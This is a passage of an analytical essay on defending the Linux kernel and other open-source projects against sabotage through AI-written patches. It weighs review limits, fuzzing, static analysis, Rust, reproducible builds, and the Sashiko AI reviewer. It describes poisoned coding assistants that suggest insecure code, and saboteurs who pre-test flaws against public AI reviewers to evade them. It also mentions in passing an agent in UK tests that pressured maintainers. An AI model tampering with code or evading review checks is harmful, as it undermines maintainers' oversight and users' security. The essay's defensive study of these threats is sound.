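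The kernel's guidelines partly avoid the need to judge a sender's intent. A maintainer can refuse a patch because the sender cannot explain it, without deciding whether the sender is careless, dishonest or lacking in knowledge. This would not stop a well-prepared saboteur, but senders could no longer excuse a bad patch by saying they did not understand it.

### How people treat code from an AI

The person who submits an AI-written patch is supposed to be its first reviewer. A 2024 experiment gives some reason to doubt how well people do this. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Sanghak Oh and colleagues asked 30 professional developers to complete three programming tasks. Some had an assistant that wrote whole pieces of code on request, some had one that completed code as they typed, and others had no AI help. The researchers had tampered with the assistants to make them suggest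 insecure code.

Developers with the assistant that wrote code on request were more likely to produce insecure programs than those in the other groups. One possible reason is that people who receive finished code may check only that it works, whereas typing it themselves would make them think about each line. In a separate survey of 238 developers and students by the same researchers, many trusted such tools without considering that somebody might have tampered with them.

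The models of 2024 were much weaker than today's, and 30 people in three groups is a small sample. Newer models probably make fewer accidental security errors. That does not prevent deliberate tampering and may make it harder to catch, because people tend to check a tool less closely after it has been right many times.

More recent studies of what happens after submission do not all agree. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI help and found that most were closed without explicit review. Contributors who owned little or none of the code they were changing got their AI-assisted requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, often merging in less than a day. For work done without AI, the pattern was reversed, and these contributors waited longer than core members.

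This result is close to the opposite of what a cautious project would want. Some of it may be harmless, because outsiders may choose simpler tasks when they use AI, or a maintainer may read a change carefully and accept it without comment. But if the result holds generally, an unknown person with an AI tool can sometimes get code accepted more easily than a longtime contributor.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, people treated AI-written changes slightly more carefully than others. The researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9 percent more comments, and took about 20 percent longer to merge after the first review. The company decided which pull requests to label, so the comparison may be uneven.

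Both results can be true. Reviewers might well ask more questions of a colleague whose work their team has to maintain than of a stranger whose fix looks finished. The extra care at the company was small compared with the general decline, since by the end nearly everything was AI-written and almost a third of it had no human reviewer. Earlier studies that He and colleagues summarise found that projects accepted pull requests from AI agents less often, but merged the accepted ones faster.

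### How long would it take to read half a million lines?

Bun is a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. In July 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, completed a port of it with AI. The port came to 535,496 lines and took 11 days, an average of almost 49,000 lines a day.

To estimate how long a person would need to read that much code, it helps to start with a normal pace. In 2009 Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk reported that reviewing 200 lines an hour or fewer was effective, and that people working at that pace found more than half of the defects. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need

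535,496 / 200 ≈ 2,677 hours.

At the Pvote experts' combined pace of 20 hours per 100 lines, the figure would be

535,496 / 100 × 20 ≈ 107,099 hours.

That total combines several people reading the same lines, so the best reviewer's 70 minutes is a reasonable middle case.

| Pace | Hours for the whole port | People needed to finish in 11 eight-hour days |
|---|---|---|
| 200 lines an hour | 2,677 | 31 |
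| The best Pvote reviewer, 100 lines in 70 minutes | 6,247 | 71 |
| All the Pvote reviewers, 100 lines in 20 hours | 107,099 | About 1,217 |

Even the fastest of these would take five people 13 weeks of full-time work. The slowest would take one person about 54 years of full-time work.

These estimates assume that every line takes equally long to review, whether it is a comment, a test or part of a difficult algorithm. Skipping comments and blank lines would save time. They also assume that the work grows only in proportion to the program's length, which is probably too optimistic. Many flaws depend on how distant parts of the code interact, and a program of half a million lines has far more of these interactions than one of 460. Kemerer and Paulk's figures also come from people checking their own small programs for honest mistakes, which is easier than searching a stranger's work for deliberately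 hidden flaws.

A port of an existing program is easier to check than new code. It should do what the old program did, so a reader can compare the two. The developers who repaired WireGuard for FreeBSD did this with the OpenBSD version. Tests that worked on the old program may also work on the new one. Such comparisons could quickly find many accidental differences, but they are less useful for finding a flaw that appears only under conditions nobody thought to test.

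A project that wants a port like this within weeks has to accept most of the code without a human reading it closely. That could be sensible for some programs, but it would be a very poor choice for a kernel.

### Rules for different levels of privilege

A project could base its rules for AI-written patches on what the code can reach, and apply them to every patch. Rules that depend on contributors disclosing AI use would probably miss most of it, judging by experience with the Assisted-by tag.

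Kernel code and other code with similar privileges need the strictest rules. The person who signs a patch should be able to say which other code calls the changed function and what happens in that code when something fails. Nobody had checked this before the kernel accepted the line that caused CVE-2019-12819. A reviewer who knows the neighbouring code should then be asked explicitly to look for security problems in the patch, because this request made a large difference in the experiments on reviewers.

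Maintainers of such code should also accept only as much as they can read. A maintainer with ten hours a week for review can cover about 2,000 lines at Kemerer and Paulk's pace. If 5,000 lines arrive, the other 3,000 should wait, however good they look. Automatic reviewers such as Sashiko, which the kernel has recently introduced, may help maintainers decide what to read first. Limiting how many unreviewed patches each newcomer can have in the queue would stop one person with an AI tool from filling it.

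Delaying patches leaves some real vulnerabilities open for longer, so urgent fixes should be able to go first, but only with a test that demonstrates the bug. The kernel's rules for AI tools already recommend including such a test, and a maintainer can run it without trusting the sender. Repeated complaints about the delay should not move a patch forward, since both the XZ attackers and the agent in the UK tests relied on pressure.

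Some code outside the kernel should get the same treatment, including the code that checks messages crossing a sandbox's boundary, and the build scripts and release archives that Jia Tan used. An AI tool that changes hundreds of files at once may change some of this code incidentally, so the author should put any changes to it in a separate patch.

The developers of a sandboxed password manager can accept AI-written changes to menus and help pages after a quick look, but they should read any change to code that handles passwords as carefully as they would read kernel code.

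Light review is reasonable even for very large AI-written changes to a sandboxed game with little to steal. The developers should reconsider if they later give the game more access, because code that nobody has read could then use that access too.

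## Checks that do not depend on a human noticing

Automatic checks exposed some of the flaws that reviewers missed or never saw. KASAN found the memory error behind CVE-2019-12819, and a nightly comparison of files revealed the altered copy of Linux in 2003. Such checks apply equally to every patch, even when the maintainer is tired or trusts the sender. But open-source projects usually publish their tools along with their code, so a saboteur can study most of these checks in advance.

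### Testing with random inputs

Google runs syzbot, a service that tests the Linux kernel continuously by fuzzing. Its fuzzer, syzkaller, generates short programs made of system calls, the requests programs make to the kernel. Developers have described what each call accepts, so the generated programs are random but mostly valid. The kernel records which code each program reaches, and syzkaller keeps the programs that reach new code and alters them to reach more.

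KASAN and similar tools run inside the tested kernel and report memory errors that would otherwise be silent. After a crash, syzbot tries to find a short program that reproduces it, then emails the result to the developers responsible. By 2024 its public dashboard listed more than 5,000 kernel bugs as fixed and roughly a thousand as open.

syzbot tests mostly on virtual machines, so it reaches little of the code for hardware those machines lack. It also has trouble with bugs that need a long sequence of steps or very precise timing. Code that handles failures used to be another weak spot, but syzkaller can now make operations such as memory allocation fail on purpose. The bug in CVE-2019-12819 appeared only after a failure, so this kind of testing could plausibly have exposed it sooner.

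A more basic limit is that a fuzzer detects only bugs that produce a visible symptom. It won't detect that a program has received access it should not have unless somebody has written a test for that access rule. The stray full stop in XZ's Landlock check caused no crash or memory error, and a missing permission check in the kernel wouldn't either.

A saboteur could run syzkaller on a patch before sending it, but a clean result would be only modest reassurance, because the search is random and syzbot never stops. If it had a 5 percent chance of triggering a particular flaw each month, the chance of finding it within two years would be

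1 − 0.95²⁴ = 0.71, or 71 percent.

That could still leave a saboteur enough time to use the flaw.

### Searching the source for known mistakes

Static analysis examines source code without running it. An analyser might follow each path through a function and report any that use memory after releasing it. Static analysis needs no hardware, so it can check drivers that syzbot hardly reaches. Kernel developers use tools such as Smatch, Coccinelle and the commercial analyser Coverity.

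These tools look for violations of rules, so somebody must first supply or infer a rule. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025) describes BugStone, which starts with the fix for one bug and uses a language model to look for the same mistake elsewhere in the kernel. To test it, the researchers collected 1,910 kernel commits connected with earlier bug-finding studies. Of these, 850 fixed mistakes that followed 80 recurring patterns, and 39 fixed isolated misuses. The remaining 1,021 were outside BugStone's scope, for reasons such as faulty concurrency design, complicated dependencies between functions, or changes in what the code was meant to do.

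So even in a collection drawn from the work of bug-finding specialists, more than half of the patches did not suit this method. CVE-2019-12819 probably would not have suited it either, because the error depended on how drivers in other files cleaned up.

False alarms are the other limit. Al Bessey and his colleagues, who developed Coverity, wrote in 2010 that people start to ignore an analyser when more than about 30 percent of its reports are wrong. Their own target was less than 20 percent. A wrong report can also lead an honest developer to "fix" correct code. Aditya Pakki's rejected 2021 patch came from a new analyser that he admitted was not very good.

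A saboteur can run the public analysers too, and most of them, unlike fuzzers, produce the same result every time for the same code. They are therefore much better at preventing honest mistakes of a known type than at stopping someone who has checked the patch against them. Developers can reduce the saboteur's advantage by adding rules later and running them over the whole kernel, including code accepted years ago.

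### What Rust prevents

Rust is a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. Each piece of memory has one owner, and the compiler inserts the instruction to release it when the owner has finished. If other code could still be using the memory by then, the compiler rejects the program. Parts of a Rust program can share an object by counting its users, as the kernel does in C, but Rust adjusts the count automatically. The extra call that caused CVE-2019-12819 would be hard to write by accident in ordinary Rust.

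The kernel has accepted Rust code since version 6.1 in December 2022, and maintainers agreed at their December 2025 meeting in Tokyo that Rust was no longer an experiment. Most of the kernel is still written in C. Greg Kroah-Hartman has argued for using Rust in new drivers because it prevents many small mistakes, such as use-after-free errors and faulty clean-up after a failure, and leaves maintainers more time to look for logic errors.

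In 2024 Zhaofeng Li and colleagues examined 240 vulnerabilities in Linux drivers to see how many Rust would have eliminated. They concluded that the language alone would have eliminated 82 of them, or 34 percent. Another 113 would have been eliminated only if the programmer had also used particular techniques, and the other 45 would have remained. A saboteur would not use those techniques voluntarily, so unless reviewers insist on them, the 34 percent figure is more relevant to hidden vulnerabilities.

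Rust's compiler can't check everything a kernel does. Code that controls hardware or calls existing C functions often has to go in a block marked `unsafe`, where the programmer promises to follow rules the compiler cannot enforce. The first catalogued vulnerability in the kernel's Rust code, CVE-2025-68260, involved such a block in Binder, which Android programs use to communicate. Two tasks could change the same list at once and crash the machine. The block had a comment arguing that it was safe, but the argument did not cover one case.

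Even so, the `unsafe` marker helps reviewers. In C, almost any line might contain a memory error, whereas in Rust a reviewer can search for `unsafe` and concentrate on those blocks and the code they rely on. A saboteur who wanted to add a memory error would have to put it in that code, where reviewers already expect one.

Memory-safe languages still allow logic errors. The libarchive patch replaced a function with a less safe one, and an equivalent change would compile in Rust. So would a driver that never checks whether a user has permission to change a setting. If projects move to safer languages, saboteurs will probably rely more on such flaws, so the fall in accidental memory errors is likely to overstate how much harder sabotage has become.

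### Comparing the program with its source

Reviewers read source code, but most people install programs that someone else has compiled from it. In 2020 attackers exploited this gap at SolarWinds, which makes network-management software. Their malware changed a source file while the company's computers were compiling the program, then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the result as genuine and distributed it to as many as 18,000 customers.

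A reproducible build gives identical output whenever somebody compiles the same source with the same tools and settings. Several organisations can compile a program independently and compare the results. If one copy differs, something has gone wrong on at least one machine. Developers first have to remove harmless differences, such as the compilation time or the order in which a computer lists its files. Debian's testers can now reproduce well over 90% of its packages.

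Comparing independent builds would have exposed the SolarWinds attack if anyone outside the company had been able to compile the program. It would not have exposed the XZ backdoor, because the malicious script was already in Jia Tan's release archive. Two people building from that archive would have got identical programs, both containing the backdoor.

Catching that requires a check on the archive itself. One option is signed provenance, a statement in which a build service records the source it used and the steps it followed. SLSA, a framework Google introduced in 2021, sets out levels of such evidence. If distributions had accepted XZ releases only from a service that made each archive directly from the public history, Jia Tan's extra script would have been either missing from the archive or visible in that history.

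A signature by itself is much weaker. It can prove that Jia Tan made a release, but everyone already believed that. Keys can also be stolen, and a signed statement is only as trustworthy as the people and machines able to sign it.

A saboteur who knows about these checks can put the flaw in the reviewed source instead. The checks still help, because they remove hiding places where no reviewer would look. But reproducible builds and provenance do not protect against a flaw in the source itself, like the one in XZ's Landlock check, which Collin appears to have read and accepted.

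### How Sashiko reviews a patch

An AI reviewer can look for logic errors without a specific rule for each one. The most prominent in kernel development is Sashiko, which Google engineers built over several months. Gushchin (2026) announced on 17 March, in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, that Sashiko was reviewing every patch sent to the main kernel list and several others, using Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google pays for the computing, but the project belongs to the Linux Foundation.

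Besides the changed lines, Sashiko's model can read the surrounding code, the kernel's history, and subsystem-specific instructions that Chris Mason, a kernel developer, began writing. The Linux Foundation's documentation, *sashiko 0.2.5*, divides a review into 11 stages. The first examines the purpose of the patch, and the second compares the code with the author's message and looks for undocumented side effects. The next five cover the order in which code runs, the release of memory, locking, security and hardware. The last four combine the findings, test them against the code, estimate their severity and write a polite email.

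Several stages check for the kinds of problems human reviewers missed in earlier cases. The second stage is meant to catch changes like the unexplained loss of `__read_mostly` from Levin's patch, and the fourth covers errors like CVE-2019-12819. Every patch also gets a security review, and a model won't start to overlook the instruction to do one, as a busy maintainer might.

Reading this much takes a lot of computing. Gushchin put the average at 3.5 million tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads or writes) per review. One such review for each of the 18,765 changes in Linux 7.3 would take about 66 billion tokens, not counting revised versions and rejected patches.

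### What the 53.6 percent measures

Gushchin tested Sashiko on the bugs corrected by 1,000 recent kernel fixes with the "Fixes:" tag, which Qu also relied on. Sashiko found 53.6 percent of the bugs, up from the low thirties two months earlier. He attributed the improvement to better models and instructions. He did not filter out difficult cases, and said some of the bugs, such as performance problems, were very hard or impossible to see by reading the code.

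Human reviewers had missed every one of these bugs, or the kernel would not have needed the fixes, so people could only score zero on this test. The Linux Foundation's documentation says that this puts Sashiko, "in some sense", above the human level. But a test made only from bugs that Sashiko had missed would give Sashiko zero, and people would outscore it by catching even one.

The figure is better understood as the share of bugs a second reviewer finds after the first has missed them. Take 1,000 faulty patches and suppose that human reviewers stop 56.6 percent, the baseline for accidental use-after-free bugs. They catch 566 and miss 434. If Sashiko finds 53.6 percent of the rest, it adds about 233, for a combined catch rate of

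(566 + 233) / 1,000 = 0.80, or 80 percent.

This would reduce an attacker's chance of getting a flaw through in three attempts, with no penalty for failure, from 82 percent to 49 percent.

Sashiko's detection rate on its own is much less clear, because the test didn't include the 566 bugs that people catch. The rate would be 23 percent if it found none of those and 80 percent if it found all of them. It very probably finds many, since bugs that people notice tend to be easier, but only a test on both groups of bugs could show whether Sashiko or a typical maintainer finds more.

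The calculation also mixes different kinds of bug, since Wu and Lu's rate covers use-after-free errors and Gushchin's test covered anything that needed fixing. Both leave out bugs that nobody has found yet, which may be harder for Sashiko as well as for people to find. Even when Sashiko finds a bug, somebody has to read the finding, believe it and act on it to stop the patch, so an AI review still depends partly on human judgement.

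### False alarms and the maintainers' response

According to Sashiko's documentation, its false positive rate is "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and most of the false positives are debatable rather than plainly wrong. But the day after the announcement, Lorenzo Stoakes, who helps maintain the kernel's memory-management code, wrote that Sashiko had got "quite a bit wrong" and was noisier than running Mason's instructions through Anthropic's model Claude. He did not want it to send reviews by email yet.

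In a later message that day, Stoakes estimated that about half of the findings on one set of his own patches were useful and half were noise. But the useful half had led him to fix several bugs, and he called the tool "definitely useful". His estimate covers only that set, and he may have counted correct but trivial remarks as noise. Coverity's developers would have considered 20 percent noise just about acceptable and 50 percent far too high.

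Some unwanted findings are correct but concern somebody else's bug. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), by a Microsoft engineer who works on Linux, sorted 466 findings from 204 reviews of memory-management patches. It sorted them by phrases in the text and did not test whether they were correct.

| What the finding was about | Share of findings | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| The submitted patch | 72% | 74 words |
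| How the patch interacts with existing code | 12% | 103 words |
| A problem that was already there | 9% | 62 words |
| Unclear | 8% | 47 words |

The existing problems were concentrated in 19 percent of the reviews, where they took up more than a quarter of the text on average. A contributor who gets such a review may feel obliged to deal with a bug unrelated to the patch. This annoys the contributor but helps against sabotage, because a later patch to nearby code gives Sashiko another chance to detect a flaw already in the kernel.

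The 12 percent of findings about interactions are especially interesting because a reviewer of the patch behind CVE-2019-12819 needed to make this kind of connection. But we can't tell how well Sashiko makes such connections without knowing how many of these findings were right.

Developers can reduce false alarms by making the tool more cautious, but it then misses more bugs. Gushchin wrote in April that such adjustments were easy but always had drawbacks, and that moving from one version of Gemini to the next had helped more. He had also considered sending out only the most severe findings, such as memory corruption. That would be sensible for overworked maintainers, but a saboteur's flaw might not look severe. For example, a tool could easily have rated the full stop in XZ's Landlock check as a typo. *Learning From Developers* (2026) takes a different approach. It studies ten years of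 patch review in memory management, then presents FLINT, a tool that combines a language model with explicit rules. The paper reports a false-positive rate 1.6 times lower than in its comparison, and two issues found in a recent version of Linux.

By the summer the argument was about whether contributors should have to receive AI reviews at all. Laurent Pinchart objected to sending them directly to a patch's author. Punto Informatico's *Linus Torvalds difende l'AI su Linux per trovare i bug* reports that an earlier trial of this had disappointed people because many comments were wrong or misleading, and maintainers had to check them. Gushchin replied that making a person check and forward every review would defeat the purpose of automating them.

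Torvalds sided with the tool in a message reproduced in Phoronix's *Linus Torvalds Reaffirms That Linux Is Not "Anti-AI"*. He called AI clearly useful and told developers who could not accept that to start their own version of Linux or leave. He also acknowledged that the tools could be painful and said they had to help maintainers "instead of just causing them pain".

Pinchart's concern seems reasonable even if Sashiko finds many real bugs. A new contributor may not be able to tell which findings are wrong, and may damage a correct patch while trying to address them. In slides for networking developers, Red Hat warned that in the early stages contributors would get feedback only from Sashiko. It also noted that AI reviews vary from run to run and can miss poor design choices.

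The argument for accepting some of these drawbacks is that reviewers are scarce. Gushchin and Brewer (2026) argue in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* that the speed of large open-source projects has always depended on reviewing code rather than writing it. The networking maintainers have come to rely on AI reviews for this reason, although Jakub Kicinski warns that "the LLMs can only do so much" (quoted in Open Source Watch's *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever*).

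### Tests with planted bugs

Gushchin's test used accidental bugs, while the best-known early test of an AI reviewer on planted ones came from OpenAI in June 2024. Nat McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to write criticisms of code. They paid contractors to add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had found it during a review. The researchers then trained the model on people's ratings of different criticisms, including whether they mentioned the planted bug.

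CriticGPT found more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made naturally, people preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to human ones 63 percent of the time. CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent problems than human reviewers did. People working with CriticGPT found about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent problems.

The contractors wanted their bugs to be hard to find, which makes the bugs more relevant to sabotage than ordinary mistakes are. But the programs were short answers to users' questions, and most bugs could be seen in one part of the code. The contractors also did not have to invent a believable reason for changing a large existing program or answer a maintainer's questions about the change.

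AI reviewers have since gained access to whole projects. The one OpenAI described in December 2025, part of its programming tool Codex, can search a project and run code to check a suspicion. OpenAI accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. It reported that developers changed their code after just over half of the reviewer's comments. A developer may change code to satisfy a wrong comment or ignore a correct one, so this figure measures how people respond more than how often the reviewer is right.

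Companies that sell AI reviewers also test them on planted defects. Qodo's *Announcing $70M in Series B funding* describes a test in which the company added defects to 100 real pull requests from open-source projects. The pull requests contained 580 issues in all. Qodo's own product came first among the eight tested, with an F1 score of 60.1 percent.

An F1 score combines recall, the share of real issues found, with precision, the share of reports that are correct:

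F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A tool that found 60 percent of the issues with 60 percent precision would score about 60 percent, and so would one that found 45 percent with 90 percent precision. Even with no false alarms, a tool must find at least 43 percent of the issues to score 60.1 percent. The best tool may therefore have missed more than half of the issues, or far fewer.

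Qodo designed the test in which its own tool came first, which is a reason for caution, although it published the test and the tools' reviews. The issues in the test included poor coding practice as well as bugs, and Qodo does not describe them as disguised.

Nobody seems to have published a test in which Sashiko reviews kernel patches with deliberately hidden flaws. This would be easier to arrange than a test on human maintainers, since a model can review a private copy of the kernel without anyone deceiving volunteers or risking the merge of a flawed patch. Researchers could include correct patches for comparison. Because a model reads the author's message as a person does, and may give it too much weight, they could also pair the same patches with misleading and neutral messages to see how much the message affects the result.

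### Do different models miss different bugs?

A model that reviews its own patch may repeat a mistake it made while writing it. If it wrongly treats a function as never failing, it could leave out the code for handling failure and then approve the patch. Different models from the same company may also share mistakes, because the company may have trained them on much of the same text.

A model can still be useful for checking its own work. CriticGPT and ChatGPT came from the same family of models, and CriticGPT still found ChatGPT's mistakes. Searching a function for memory errors is a different task from writing it, so a model may re-examine an assumption it made while writing. People also find some of their own mistakes when they reread their work, though they would be unwise to rely on rereading.

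Using models from different companies should help. In April 2026, replying to Kharat (2026), *Recommended local LLM-assisted review for netdev submissions?*, Kicinski said that Google ran Sashiko on Gemini while the networking developers ran it on Claude, and that "they find different things". He thought it would be ideal to use all three major models and combine the results, but the networking developers could not afford it. By August they could, with money and access from Meta. A post by davidgerard quotes Kicinski as writing that reviewing each patch with several models "eliminates some hallucinations".

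Kicinski gave no figures, and the gain depends heavily on how much the models' misses overlap. If one model finds 53.6 percent of the bugs that people missed, and a second independently does equally well, together they find

1 − 0.464² = 0.78, or 78 percent.

If the second finds only a quarter of what the first missed, the total is 65 percent. Sashiko's results vary between runs on the same input, so a fair test of model diversity would compare two different models against two runs of the same model.

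How maintainers combine the results matters as much. Keeping every finding from either model catches the most bugs but also keeps both models' false alarms. Keeping only the findings that both models report removes most false alarms, but two independent models that each catch 53.6 percent of the bugs would both catch only 29 percent (0.536²). The networking developers use several models partly to remove false alarms, so they may be missing some of the extra bugs that several models could catch. One compromise is to have the second model try to disprove each of the first model's findings, and to drop a finding only when the second model can point to a reason in the code.

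Evidence from other tasks suggests that different models' errors are far from independent. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. These were mostly multiple-choice questions with only a few possible wrong answers, so the 60 percent figure does not apply directly to code review. The finding is still a good reason not to use the 78 percent figure for planning.

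Human programmers can also make overlapping mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people independently write a program to the same specification and ran each version on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same cases much more often than would be expected by chance, because some parts of the problem were difficult for everyone.

People and models may be the most useful combination of reviewers, since they have learned about code in very different ways. Gushchin's test supports this, because Sashiko found over half of the bugs that people had missed. The test does not show how often people find bugs that Sashiko misses, which maintainers would need to know before reducing human review.

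### A saboteur with the same tools

Sashiko probably detects a smaller share of deliberate bugs than of accidental ones, because anyone can download it for free. An honest author who runs it before submitting a patch will fix the bugs it finds, but a saboteur can use it to choose flaws it doesn't report.

A simple example shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of all flaws are easy for an AI reviewer, which reports them in 80 percent of runs, and the other half are hard, at 20 percent. The reviewer catches 50 percent overall. If saboteurs submit only flaws that survived one run of the same tool, four-fifths of the submitted flaws are hard ones. The maintainers' own run then catches

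0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, or 32 percent.

The variation between runs helps here, because a tool that always gave the same answer would catch none of these flaws. Maintainers can also use a model that most people don't have access to, or keep some of their instructions private, although secrecy would make the tool harder for honest contributors to use and for others to check. Krzysztof Kozlowski already objects to recording AI reviews in the kernel's history because the analysis comes from a closed system. Gushchin answered that Sashiko itself is open and can run on open models, but that these were not as good as the best closed ones.

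A saboteur can also answer an AI's finding with a confident but false explanation, and a busy maintainer who has seen many false alarms may accept it. If the AI can't produce a test that triggers the error, a maintainer who knows the code should judge the explanation.

A saboteur cannot test a patch against models that don't exist yet. An accepted flaw stays in the public source, where anyone can search for it again with a newer system, as Carlini and colleagues did with code up to 27 years old. Sashiko's detection rate rose by about 20 percentage points in two months. If developers regularly recheck old code as the tools improve, a saboteur who needs a flaw to last for years takes a much larger risk than one who needs it for only a few weeks.
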